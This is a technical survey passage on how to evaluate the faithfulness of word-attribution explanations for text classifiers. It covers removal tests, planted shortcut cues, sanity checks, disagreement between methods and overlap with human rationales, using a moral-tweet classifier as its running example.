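Retraining is necessary only because ordinary classifiers can't handle missing words. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) addresses this by training the classifier to handle them. RoBERTa's general training already includes masks, but only over about 15% of the text, and the model may lose this ability during fine-tuning. The paper therefore masks a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, in half of the examples in each training batch and leaves the other half intact. The evaluator can then mask words and rerun the same classifier without retraining it.

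On 16 datasets, masked fine-tuning did not lower performance on ordinary text, although it took about twice as many passes through the data. To test whether masked texts had become familiar to the classifiers, the researchers first hid every word, so that the best a classifier could do was guess the most common label. Classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than that, while those with masked fine-tuning matched it. The researchers also compared the network's internal values for the masked test texts with those for randomly masked texts, which should be normal for it. With masked fine-tuning, the test texts were almost never detectably unusual. The researchers point out that this doesn't prove the texts were normal, but earlier studies had not checked.

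They then ranked nine explanation methods by masking the top words, recomputing the explanation and masking again. On a film review task, plain gradients scored 40%, Integrated Gradients 106% and leave-one-out 171%. Leave-one-out masks each word in turn and records the fall in the classifier's score. A method can score above 100% if it distinguishes words that support a label from words that oppose it, because removing only the supporting words can push the classifier to the opposite label, which is worse than guessing.

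The top method, at 187%, searched directly for the masking order that hurts the classifier most. Because it optimises the test itself, its win is better evidence about the search than about explanations. The result is still useful if the evaluator accepts this test as the definition of faithfulness, because a computer can then search for faithful explanations.

This approach can't assess a classifier that somebody else has trained in the ordinary way, and it applies directly only to models that have a mask token, such as BERT and RoBERTa. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also couldn't measure how much masked fine-tuning itself improves explanations, because the comparison would need a valid score for an ordinary classifier. These limitations are minor for a research group that is about to fine-tune BERT on moral tweets anyway. The group can then test the same classifier it uses, which isn't possible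 with either version of ROAR.

### What the measures disagree about

None of these repairs settles the conflict between rationales A and B. Even a classifier that handled every fragment perfectly could depend on one pair of words and be satisfied by another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that conflicts like this are not errors of measurement. They break each measure into three choices: which altered texts to compare with the original, what response from the classifier counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results for one text. They rewrite eight existing measures in this form, including these five:

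| Measure | Altered texts | What counts in the explanation's favour | How results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The text without the rationale | The score falls | Single comparison |
| AOPC | The text without its top words, at several lengths | The score falls | Average |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | The score stays high | Single comparison |
| Infidelity | Randomly altered versions of the text | The fall matches the one that the words' numbers predict | Average squared error |
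| Faithfulness correlation | The text without random sets of words | Sets with larger totals cause larger falls | Correlation |

Comprehensiveness and its AOPC version differ only in the texts they compare. The version that counts label changes differs from the original in what counts as a favourable response. ROAR doesn't fit the scheme because it changes the model as well as the input.

Shanklin and colleagues show how sharply these measures can conflict. They construct a model with four features and a score of 20, and three explanations of it, each the most faithful by a different measure. The first predicts exactly how much the score falls when each feature is removed, so its infidelity is 0, against 25.5 and 28 for the others. The second has the best sufficiency, at 13 against 19 and 14 (lower is better). The third has the best comprehensiveness, at 19 against 14 and 15 (higher is better).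 The model behaves reasonably, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

They argue that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation has to be accurate about the model, but a list of highlighted words could mean that the label depended on those words or that they were enough to produce it. Until someone specifies which is meant, a measure has nothing definite to check. The evaluator should therefore justify the measure by the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and the purpose it serves.

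When a US lender refuses a loan, the law requires it to state the principal reasons, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed using Shapley values to choose them. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley rule splits the 4 points equally, 2 for each factor, so a notice that lists two reasons would name missed payments and recent applications. But correcting either factor in that pair would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either reason on the notice. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

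Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix that case but fail where either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one problem then changes nothing, so the ranking would credit neither. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that handles both cases, but they argue that the purpose of the notice is better served by comparing the applicant with someone who barely qualified than with the much stronger profile in the bank's illustration. They leave the other two choices, what counts as a favourable response and how to combine results, for later work. Their one case study therefore justifies part of one choice out of three, which suggests that working out a measure from its purpose will often be hard.

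### Reliable measures and suitable ones

Other research looks for the measure that works best in general. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* adopts comprehensiveness and sufficiency because Chan and colleagues compared them with four other measures in 2022 and found that they rated more faithful explanations higher and were quick to compute. According to Shanklin and colleagues, that comparison looked at how often each measure rated a faithful explanation above a random one. A measure that fails this test isn't worth using. But A and B would both easily beat random words, so the test doesn't help us choose between them, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagree about which is better.

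Shanklin and colleagues are right that deciding what to measure comes first, but reliability is no less important. A moderator who needs a few words that justify a decision has good reason to choose sufficiency, but will still get a misleading answer if the classifier behaves erratically on fragments. Sarpong and Commey note that studies using the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. They propose a ten-item checklist so that researchers at least state the assumptions behind an attribution.

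If a measure can be justified by its use, an evaluator with eight to choose from who has already seen the results can usually think of a purpose that suits whichever measure gives the most flattering result. The evaluator should therefore fix the measure, the sample and the pass mark in advance.

Comprehensiveness suits a social scientist who suspects that "cheating" labels depend on the names of politicians, because it tests for dependence. Words can be replaced instead of deleted, which can keep the text grammatical. For example, replacing "senator" with "plumber" gives "Our own plumber cheated us and lied about it", so broken grammar would be unlikely to explain a fall in the score. "Plumber" has its own associations, and trying several replacements would show whether the result depends on them.

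## Testing explanations where the right answer is known

Removal tests can disagree about which words mattered, and for ordinary texts the right answer isn't known. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* treats this as a bigger problem than the strange texts that deletion produces. Evaluators can avoid the problem by creating cases with a known answer and checking whether an explanation method finds it.

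The known answer has to be about the classifier and not just the data, as Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti point out in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026). When two words always occur together, the data can't show which one the classifier uses. One way to be certain is to build the classifier by hand. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs artificial data with handmade networks, so the correct attribution follows from the design. But few people need to explain a network like that. To test explanations of an ordinary trained classifier, the evaluator has to influence what it learns and then check that it learned what was intended.

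### Planting a cue

Suppose an evaluator copies some tweets and inserts a made-up word, either "zorp" or "blik", into each copy. Every copy with "zorp" gets the label "cheating" and every copy with "blik" gets "non-moral", whatever the tweet is about. A classifier trained on the originals and the copies should learn this rule. When it labels a new tweet containing "zorp", a faithful explanation should rank "zorp" first.

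Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a protocol in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* They used sentences from film reviews (about 20 tokens each), full film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not toxic. They added artificial examples to each dataset, making it 20% larger. In the simplest version, a single invented token determined the label. In a harder version, it did so only if a second invented token was also present. In another, the order of two tokens determined the label.

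The researchers then checked that the classifiers used the cues. On test texts where only the cue predicted the label, every classifier trained with the cue scored at least 99.7%. Classifiers trained without it scored 50%, so nothing else in those texts predicted the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

The table shows precision, the share of top-ranked words that belonged to the cue. Precision covers the top word for a single-token cue and the top two words for a two-token cue. The two-token results are for the version in which the second token has to be present.

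| Method | BERT, sentences, one token | BERT, sentences, two tokens | BERT, full reviews, two tokens | LSTM, sentences, one token | LSTM, sentences, two tokens | LSTM, full reviews, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
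| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 variants | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

The first two rows use the same gradients. A gradient contains one number for every number in a word's vector, and the evaluator has to reduce these to a single score. Using the gradient's length as the score works almost perfectly for BERT, while averaging the gradient's numbers lets positive and negative ones cancel out. Some researchers had rejected the length because it is never negative and so can't show whether a word counts for or against a label.

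Other settings matter nearly as much. With a single-token cue in the Wikipedia comments, Integrated Gradients found the cue in 69% of texts when explaining BERT's raw score, but in only about 27% when explaining the probability. LIME found it in 67% of texts with 100 variants per text and in 98% with 1,000. A study that reports only that it used Integrated Gradients therefore leaves out much of what determines the result.

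Success with one token also doesn't guarantee success with two. For the LSTM, gradient times input was perfect on the one-token cue but fell to 0.35 on the two-token cue in full reviews. A precision near 0.50 can mean that a method finds one token and ranks the other far down. For the LSTM on the Wikipedia comments, gradient length scored 0.54 on the two-token cue, but a reader would have had to go down to the 26th word in the ranking on average to find both tokens.

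### Making sure the classifier needs the cue

A classifier may ignore a cue that matches the label perfectly if the rest of the text also predicts the label. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, prevent this by making the rest of the text less predictive. With two labels, they keep each original label with probability r and otherwise flip it, then add a cue that matches the resulting label. A classifier that ignores the cue can't be expected to exceed an accuracy of r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. If r is 0.5, any accuracy reliably above 50% must come from the cue.

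They tried this on beer reviews with random labels, changing every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. An LSTM with attention reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have relied on the articles, yet they received only 8.6% of its attention. Articles made up 7.9% of the words, so this is barely better than chance. In recursive ROAR, by contrast, attention did well on most tasks.

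In a variant, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label. The first model put almost all its attention on them, but over 11 training runs these articles' average share of attention was 15.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. The precision figures from Bastings and colleagues come from one run per classifier, so small differences between them may not mean much.

Zhou and colleagues also warn that a classifier can use the absence of a cue. If only the cheating tweets contain "zorp", the classifier can recognize the others because "zorp" is missing, so an explanation for those tweets has no word to highlight. The article experiment mostly avoids this problem because the same kind of word carries the cue under both labels.

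### Realistic cues and unknown ones

Invented tokens in a sixth of the training data are easier to detect than the cues a classifier learns from real text. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) make this objection in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* and use actors' names as a subtler cue. They planted one name in positive film reviews and another in negative ones, then trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify the reviews.

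Actors' names in 0.3% of the training reviews were enough to mislead the classifier. When the researchers inserted the name of the actor associated with positive reviews into negative ones, accuracy on those reviews fell from 70% to 33%. Inserting the name associated with negative reviews into positive ones lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%. When names appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews and came with the expected label 80% of the time, accuracy still fell by 4 points.

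The researchers then compared the importance that each explanation method gave to a planted name and to a random name. LIME and the researchers' own method both separated the two better than Integrated Gradients did. Their method traces the influence of particular attention heads (the parts of a transformer that compute attention weights) back to words. They designed it after studying how GPT-2 processed the same planted names, so it needs testing on other cues. A politician's name would be a similar cue for a moral classifier and would test the suspicion about senators quite directly.

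Even when a planted cue is realistic, the evaluator knows where to look. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens without that knowledge, using X-rays and photographs of dogs. Gradient methods highlighted a planted hospital tag in images that contained it, but explanations of images without the tag gave no clear sign that the model had learned to use it. Someone reading explanations of tweets that never mention a senator would have the same problem.

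The methods also highlighted the tag in models that didn't rely on it, so a high precision score could partly reflect a tendency to highlight anything unusual. An evaluator can check for this by inserting "zorp" into texts for a classifier trained without the cue. The word shouldn't rank first unless it changes the classifier's score.

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who had no warning about planted cues did not clearly reject a faulty model with any of three kinds of explanation. Among those who had a warning, only people who saw concept-based explanations rejected it.

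*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more positive, and argues that some explanation methods may reveal unknown cues. An odd word in a tweet is also easier to notice than a blurred background, one of the cues in the image study. But success on a planted cue mainly shows that people can use a method to confirm a suspicion, which is easier than finding a fault nobody suspects.

### Texts with one relevant part

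An evaluator can also test explanations without changing the classifier, by assembling texts in which only some parts should support the label. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, shuffled sentences from different documents and joined them in groups of ten. If a classifier labels such a hybrid "electronics", the word rated most important should come from a document about electronics. Each sentence stays intact, which avoids the broken grammar of deletion tests.

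The researchers used restaurant and business reviews with two possible labels and newsgroup posts on 20 topics. In a separate test, a network predicted whether a sentence's next verb would be singular or plural, and the explanation had to pick out the subject. The results below are for LSTMs. LIMSSE, the researchers' own variant of LIME, samples runs of one to six consecutive words.

| Method | Hybrid reviews | Hybrid newsgroup posts | Subject of the verb |
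|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| LIMSSE | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Random word | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

A score of 0.67 on the reviews is slightly worse than choosing a word at random. LIMSSE did best on the newsgroup hybrids, but in the verb test it hardly beat always choosing the word just before the verb, which scored 0.66. This makes sense because a subject can be more than six words away from its verb.

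The known answer in the hybrid test is only approximately right, because a positive review may contain a negative sentence and will almost certainly contain neutral ones. Poerner and colleagues therefore advise against taking the absolute scores too literally, but consider the comparisons between methods valid. The approximation could be worse for moral tweets, because annotators often disagreed about the label of a whole tweet.

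*QUACKIE* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) uses question-answering data to get a more precise right answer. The classifier decides whether a passage contains the answer to a question, and the explanation should give most importance to the sentence containing that answer. For a RoBERTa classifier on Wikipedia passages, plain gradients found this sentence 75% of the time, Integrated Gradients 67%, LIME 58% and SHAP 55%, compared with about 25% for a random choice. Limited computing power held LIME and SHAP to 100 variants per text, so both might do better with more.

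Rychener and colleagues checked the known answer by removing the answer sentence, which lowered RoBERTa's probability by 0.62 on average, while keeping only that sentence lowered it by 0.03. They read this as support for their approach. However, RoBERTa's probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so an average fall of 0.62 means that it still reported an answer in roughly 38% of passages without the answer sentence. In those passages, the sentence was enough for the prediction but not necessary, so an explanation that favoured another sentence might have been faithful.

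A newer benchmark, *LIBERTy* (2026), tests explanations based on concepts instead of words. It uses language models to write alternative versions of a text according to a causal model of how the text's attributes are related. The researchers measure how each change affects the output of the model under study and compare explanations with that effect. The texts are synthetic, but the known answer comes from the model's behaviour, so the test doesn't require the model to have learned the right rule.

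### Changing the model

If an explanation depends on what a classifier has learned, destroying that learning should change the explanation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to design two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One replaces an image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. The other trains a new model on shuffled labels, so that it can only memorize them. Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backprop hardly changed when the weights became random, and its images resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a classifier. Integrated Gradients images still looked similar to the originals, although the ranking of positive and negative values no longer matched.

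*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) applies a similar test to four pretrained transformers, including BERT and RoBERTa, on four text datasets. It compares each trained classifier with a version whose final layers are random, and with a second trained classifier that differs only in the random starting values of those layers. The two trained classifiers agreed on most labels. The table gives the average overlap between their lists of the most important 25% of tokens, which is the number of shared tokens divided by the number on either list. Two lists of ten with eight tokens in common would score 67%, and two random lists would score about 14%.

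| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and partly random classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

Only SHAP clearly distinguishes a trained classifier from a partly random one, but not for RoBERTa on full film reviews. There, SHAP's explanations for the trained model overlapped 85% with those for the partly random version and 50% with those for the other trained version.

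The paper concludes that the methods can fail both tests, but a faithful method could produce some of these results. The random versions kept BERT's or RoBERTa's pretrained layers and therefore shared much of the trained models' computation. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raise a related objection to the image tests. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, trained and random networks may both respond mainly to the digit, so similar explanations would be correct. In tasks they designed so that only one of several objects determined the label, Guided Backprop produced clearly different explanations for trained and random models. They agree that an explanation has to depend on the model but think passing this test gives little evidence about which method is better.

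The paper on text classifiers also counts it as a failure when explanations of partly random models beat random rankings in a word-removal test. This seems mistaken, because a partly random classifier still computes its label from the words, so removing the words it depends on should change the label sooner than removing random ones. The result does show that a good removal score isn't evidence that a classifier has learned anything sensible.

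Differences between the explanations of two trained classifiers are just as ambiguous. When a tweet contains redundant words, such as "cheated" and "lied", two training runs may produce classifiers that rely on different words, and different explanations would then be correct. The paper suggests redundancy as a possible cause. The instability still matters to a social scientist who wants to say which words signal cheating, because the answer may hold for only one training run. Training several classifiers and reporting the words that are important in most of them would help.

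### Checking the test itself

A low score can also mean that the test can't detect a faithful explanation. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) addresses this with pairs of sentences, made by taking a sentence with one word from a list of positive and negative words and deleting that word. The sentence must contain only one listed word because a second could keep the sentiment in place. Removing a positive word should make the model's output less positive. If the test misses such an obvious change, we can learn little about the explanation method from a low score on ordinary sentences.

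An evaluator could do the same with tweets that contain a single moral word, after confirming that deleting it changes the classifier's score. Zhou and colleagues recommend that before explaining the real classifier, developers train one that has to use a known feature and check whether their chosen explanation method finds it. For the moral classifier, this test should use the same architecture, similar tweets with a politician's name planted in them, and the exact settings intended for the real analysis. The test can rule out a method that misses the name, but a method that finds it could still miss what the real classifier has learned.

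## Comparing explanations with each other and with words people mark

Planting a cue means training a new classifier, and the result covers only that cue. Many studies instead compare an explanation with the output of another explanation method, or with the words that people marked as the reason for the label. Both comparisons are quick and need no changes to the classifier. But the other method can be wrong, and people's reasons can differ from the classifier's, so it isn't obvious what agreement with either proves.

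### Seven methods on the same classifiers

In 2023, Agiollo and three colleagues compared methods in this way in *The Quarrel of Local Post-hoc Explainers for Moral Values Classification*. They trained a separate BERT model on each of the seven domains of the Twitter corpus and another on all the tweets, keeping 30% of the tweets for testing. Macro F1 ranged from 52% on #MeToo to 88% on the hateful and offensive tweets.

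They explained the test tweets with LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, simple gradients, gradient times input and two methods that pass the output score back through the network. The first, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), divides the score among the inputs of each layer in turn, keeping the total constant. The second, layer-wise attention tracing, does the same using only the attention weights.

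Agiollo and colleagues accept that two methods may differ on a single tweet. They expected the methods to converge over many tweets, because all of them explain the same network. They therefore compared pooled scores:

1. Reduce each word to its basic form, or lemma, so that "hate" and "hates" count together.
2. Combine each lemma's scores for a given label over all the test tweets.
3. Rescale each method's combined scores to run from 0 to 1.
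4. Calculate the Pearson correlation between two methods' scores, which is 1 if they rise and fall together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. Average it over the labels.

Most pairs of methods correlated weakly or not at all. The exceptions were simple gradients, gradient times input and LRP, which had moderate to high correlations with one another. SHAP and LIME did not correlate, although both work by removing words. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients both use gradients but ​correlated little or not at all.

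### Adding scores up or averaging them

The result depends heavily on how the scores are combined in step 2. When Agiollo and colleagues added them up, word frequency made the methods seem to agree strongly. Suppose one word appears in 5,000 tweets with a score of 0.01 each time, and another appears in 10 tweets with a score of 0.9. The sums are 50 and 9, so the nearly irrelevant word looks more than five times as important. Averaging over occurrences gives 0.01 and 0.9, which reverses the order.

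Adding up each word's scores across its occurrences also makes unrelated methods look alike. Some words are thousands of times more common than others, so each method's totals mostly reflect word frequency, and this alone can make two methods correlate strongly.

The average has to be taken over the tweets that contain the word, but the printed formula, which divides by N, doesn't make this clear. If N were the total number of tweets, every word's sum would shrink by the same factor and no correlation would change. Averaging changed the correlations a great deal, so N is presumably each word's own count.

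After averaging, a word that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs a thousand times. Collections of tweets contain many rare words, and a rare word's score may reflect one odd tweet more than the classifier. Noise could therefore explain some of the weak correlations. An evaluator can leave out words with fewer than, say, 20 occurrences and check how well each method's scores correlate between two random halves of the tweets. If LIME's scores on the two halves correlate at only 0.4, a correlation of 0.3 with SHAP is not surprising.

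Ignoring the sign of the scores also raised the correlations, which suggests that the methods differ partly in whether they count a word for or against a label.

### What a conflict between methods means

Agiollo and colleagues argue that if methods don't correlate, at least one of them must be unreliable. But they also suggest that each method may pick out a different part of the model's reasoning, which seems at least as likely. Pooling removes random differences between methods but not systematic ones. If "cheated" pushes the score close to its maximum in most tweets, its gradient will be small in most of them, and so will its average gradient. But when LIME deletes the word, the score falls sharply each time. Both results are correct, and pooling more tweets wouldn't make them agree.

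Sarpong and Commey argue that conflicts like this one can come from the choices built into each method. Agreement can also come from choices that methods share. They note that one version of LRP is mathematically equivalent to gradient times input in certain simple networks. BERT is not such a network, but the relationship still makes the cluster of three methods much weaker evidence. If an evaluator chose the most important word by a vote across the seven methods, three of the votes would come from closely related methods. Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, who also wrote The Quarrel, later looked for a way to combine conflicting methods. In *From large language models to small logic programs* (2024), they set out to build global explanations from local ones that disagree.

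Other studies compare only the top of each ranking. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, defined six measures of agreement, including these:

- **Feature agreement:** the share of the top k words that two methods have in common.
- **Rank agreement:** the share of the top k words that both methods put in exactly the same position.
- **Sign agreement:** the share of the top k words that are on both lists and have the same sign.

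If one method ranks "cheated", "senator", "us" and another ranks "own", "cheated", "senator", feature agreement is 2/3 but rank agreement is zero, because both shared words are one place lower in the second ranking.

Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to an LSTM that sorts news sentences by topic. They compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, a quarter of the average sentence. For most pairs of methods, rank agreement was below 0.1, though two random rankings of 44 words would score only about 0.02. Random rankings would score 0.25 on feature agreement, and simple gradients and gradient times input scored 0.61 with each other.

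Krishna and colleagues also found that LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on photographs divided into regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90. On the news sentences, Kernel SHAP's rank correlations with other methods were only about 0.2 to 0.4. The lack of correlation between SHAP and LIME on moral tweets therefore does not generalize to all data. They suspect that disagreement grows with the number of features.

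List length also affects overlap scores. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compares five methods by dividing the number of tokens that two top-20 lists share by the number of distinct tokens across both lists, and leaves comprehensiveness and sufficiency to future work. This measure would be nearly useless on tweets. Two lists of 20 words from a 25-word tweet must share at least 15, so the score can't fall below 0.6 however much the methods disagree.

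### How practitioners choose

Of 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 said they almost always use several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all of them thought the raw numbers from different methods couldn't be compared, and instead compared the top features, their order and their signs.

In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for a model that predicts whether a defendant is at high risk of reoffending. When the two explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time it was shown and gradient times input 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was. Another third concerned the explanation matching their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

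The researchers also asked how participants resolve conflicts in their own work. Of the 14 who had encountered any, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method and two used a measure such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% use arbitrary heuristics or don't know what to do, is based on 12 of these 14 people.

Choosing between conflicting explanations by intuition is the most worrying habit, because it favors whichever explanation looks most plausible. Someone who runs six methods on "Our own senator cheated us" will probably find one that highlights "cheated", whatever the classifier relied on. It would be better to test the disagreement. If LIME ranks "senator" first and Integrated Gradients ranks "cheated" first, the evaluator can replace each word in turn and see which replacement lowers the score more. This answers a specific question about the classifier, but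 it doesn't show which method is better in general.

### Measuring overlap with human rationales

Researchers can also compare an explanation with a human rationale, the words that an annotator marked as the reason for a label. Suppose an annotator marks "cheated", "us" and "lied" in "Our own senator cheated us and lied about it". An explanation method ranks the nine words in this order: senator, cheated, lied, own, us, about, our, it, and.

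Precision is the share of highlighted words that the annotator also marked, and recall is the share of marked words that the method highlighted. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, like the F1 used for labels. Intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index, divides the number of words in both sets by the number in at least one.

| Words highlighted | Precision | Recall | Token F1 | IoU |
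|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top three | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Top five | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| All nine | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The ranking is the same in every row, so the differences come only from the cut-off. Many studies add a second cut-off. They count a text as a match if its IoU is above 0.5 and report the share of matches, often called IoU-F1. With this second cut-off, the top three words score 0 and the top five score 1.

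The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) can be calculated without choosing a number of words. One common way is to go down the ranking, note the precision at each marked word, and average these values. Here "cheated" appears second (1/2), "lied" third (2/3) and "us" fifth (3/5), so the average is 0.59. A random order of these nine words would score 0.49 on average, so short texts need a random baseline for AUPRC too.

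### Moral dictionaries as a yardstick

Agiollo and colleagues had no tweets in which people had marked the important words, so they compared the explanations with two dictionaries instead. The Moral Foundations Dictionary lists words that people picked by hand for each moral foundation. An extended version derives its word scores from texts that a large group of people annotated. On the Baltimore tweets, none of the seven methods' explanations correlated positively with either dictionary.

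The researchers call this alarming and blame the explanations. They acknowledge that BERT may have learned some concepts specific to Baltimore, but argue that it has learned human-like concepts in most language tasks and that they had only fine-tuned it. They therefore think it more reasonable to conclude that the explanation methods don't reflect how BERT reasons.

This inference is weak. BERT may well have learned from its general training what betrayal is, but fine-tuning encourages it to use any word that helps predict the label. In tweets about a single event, the names of people and places might predict the label, as the planted actors' names did for GPT-2. The Baltimore classifier also had a macro F1 of only 65%, so it often failed to label tweets as people did, let alone for the same reasons.

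Even a classifier that always chose the same labels as people could rely on different words. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, found across 24 datasets that models with identical predictions can have substantially different feature attributions. Models of the same type tended to have similar attributions, while those of different types, such as decision trees and linear models, agreed much less. This suggests that a model and a person could also reach the same label for different reasons, but it can't settle the matter because the evidence relies on attributions.

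The dictionaries are also an imperfect record of human reasons, because they list words without their context. Suppose the tweets contain 1,000 lemmas, of which 20 are in the dictionary and the rest count as zero. A perfectly faithful explanation gives a score of 1 to those 20 and to 80 other words that also affect the label, and 0 to the rest. Its correlation with the dictionary would be only 0.43. This could explain a weak positive correlation, but not the lack of one.

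The researchers may still be right, since unreliable scores would also fail to correlate with a dictionary. Two experiments would help to decide whether they are. One is to train a logistic regression on the same tweets and correlate its weights, which are known exactly, with the dictionary. If they don't correlate either, the dictionary is a poor standard for this data. The other is to replace the dictionary words in the tweets and rerun BERT. If its output hardly changes, the explanations correctly gave those words little importance.

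### Training a classifier to use the marked words

If a classifier doesn't rely on the words people consider important, one response is to train it to. Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, tried this with 7,000 Instagram comments on the posts of Brazilian politicians. Two experts marked the words behind each moral label. Training penalised the classifier for wrong labels and for differences between its last-layer attention weights and the first expert's marks. The attention weights then served as the explanation.

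The table shows the results for BERTimbau, a Portuguese version of BERT, with and without this extra penalty. The hate task has two labels, and the moral task has the five foundations plus "non-moral".

| Measure | Hate, without | Hate, with | Moral, without | Moral, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 for labels | 0.903 | 0.911 | 0.757 | 0.772 |
| Share of texts with IoU above 0.5 | 0.761 | 0.836 | 0.235 | 0.240 |
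| Token F1 | 0.846 | 0.896 | 0.725 | 0.966 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.173 | 0.153 | 0.845 | 0.906 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.066 | 0.043 | 0.055 | 0.056 |

On the hate task, overlap with the words the expert marked rose, as expected when training rewards it. Comprehensiveness fell by 0.0203, so removing the highlighted words affected the label slightly less than before. Vargas and colleagues interpret this as a sign of more concise explanations, but it could also mean that the classifier had learned to direct its attention to words that matter less to its decision. Comparing highlights of equal length would help to separate these two possibilities. Sufficiency improved on the hate task, while on the moral task comprehensiveness rose and sufficiency barely changed. These changes are small and mixed, so the evidence that the explanations became more faithful is much weaker than the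 evidence that they became more plausible.

The jump in token F1 on the moral task, from 0.725 to 0.966, is hard to accept as reported. A text has an IoU above 0.5 exactly when its token F1 is above 2/3. If token F1 averages 0.966, at least 89% of the texts must pass that threshold, but the figure in the table is 24%. The two scores can't both come from applying the published formulas to the same texts.

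A second model in the study shows that a high overlap score can prove little. A multilingual BERT, trained without the extra penalty, got only 53% of the hate labels right. Half the comments were offensive, so guessing would have given about 50%. But its token F1 against the expert's marks was 0.88. A classifier that barely works can't be basing its labels on good evidence, so this score must come from something else, perhaps from how short the comments are or how many of their words the expert marked. Scoring random highlights of the same length would have shown how much of the 0.88 was possible without a classifier.

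### When annotators mark different words

One expert's marks are convenient to compare explanations with, but another expert might have marked other words. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies two collections in which more than one person marked each post. It reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For rationales, alpha was 0.49 among the three annotators of each post in HateXplain, an English collection, and 0.62 between the two experts who annotated HateBRXplain, an earlier version of the Brazilian data. The average IoU between annotators was 0.35 in the English collection and 0.67 in the Portuguese one.

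Given these figures, an explanation with an IoU of 0.35 against one English annotator agrees with that person about as well as another annotator would. A much higher score might only mean that the classifier has learned that annotator's habits.

Researchers usually merge the marks by majority vote, which can discard a reasonable view. Suppose three people mark the senator tweet. One marks "cheated" and "lied", another "cheated" and "us", and the third "own", "senator" and "lied". The majority rationale is "cheated" and "lied". An explanation that highlights "own", "senator" and "cheated" has a token F1 of 0.40 against the majority but 0.75 against all the words that anyone marked.

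Muscato and colleagues trained classifiers on rationales merged in different ways and scored their attention weights with several measures. One training method hides some of the human marks and has the model reconstruct them before it learns the labels. Another guides attention towards the marks, much as Vargas and colleagues do. The table shows four of the results for HateXplain.

| Training method | Marks used | IoU-F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
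|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct marks | Majority | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 |
| Reconstruct marks | Any annotator's | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.239 |
| Guide attention | Majority | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 |
| Guide attention | Random tokens | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 |

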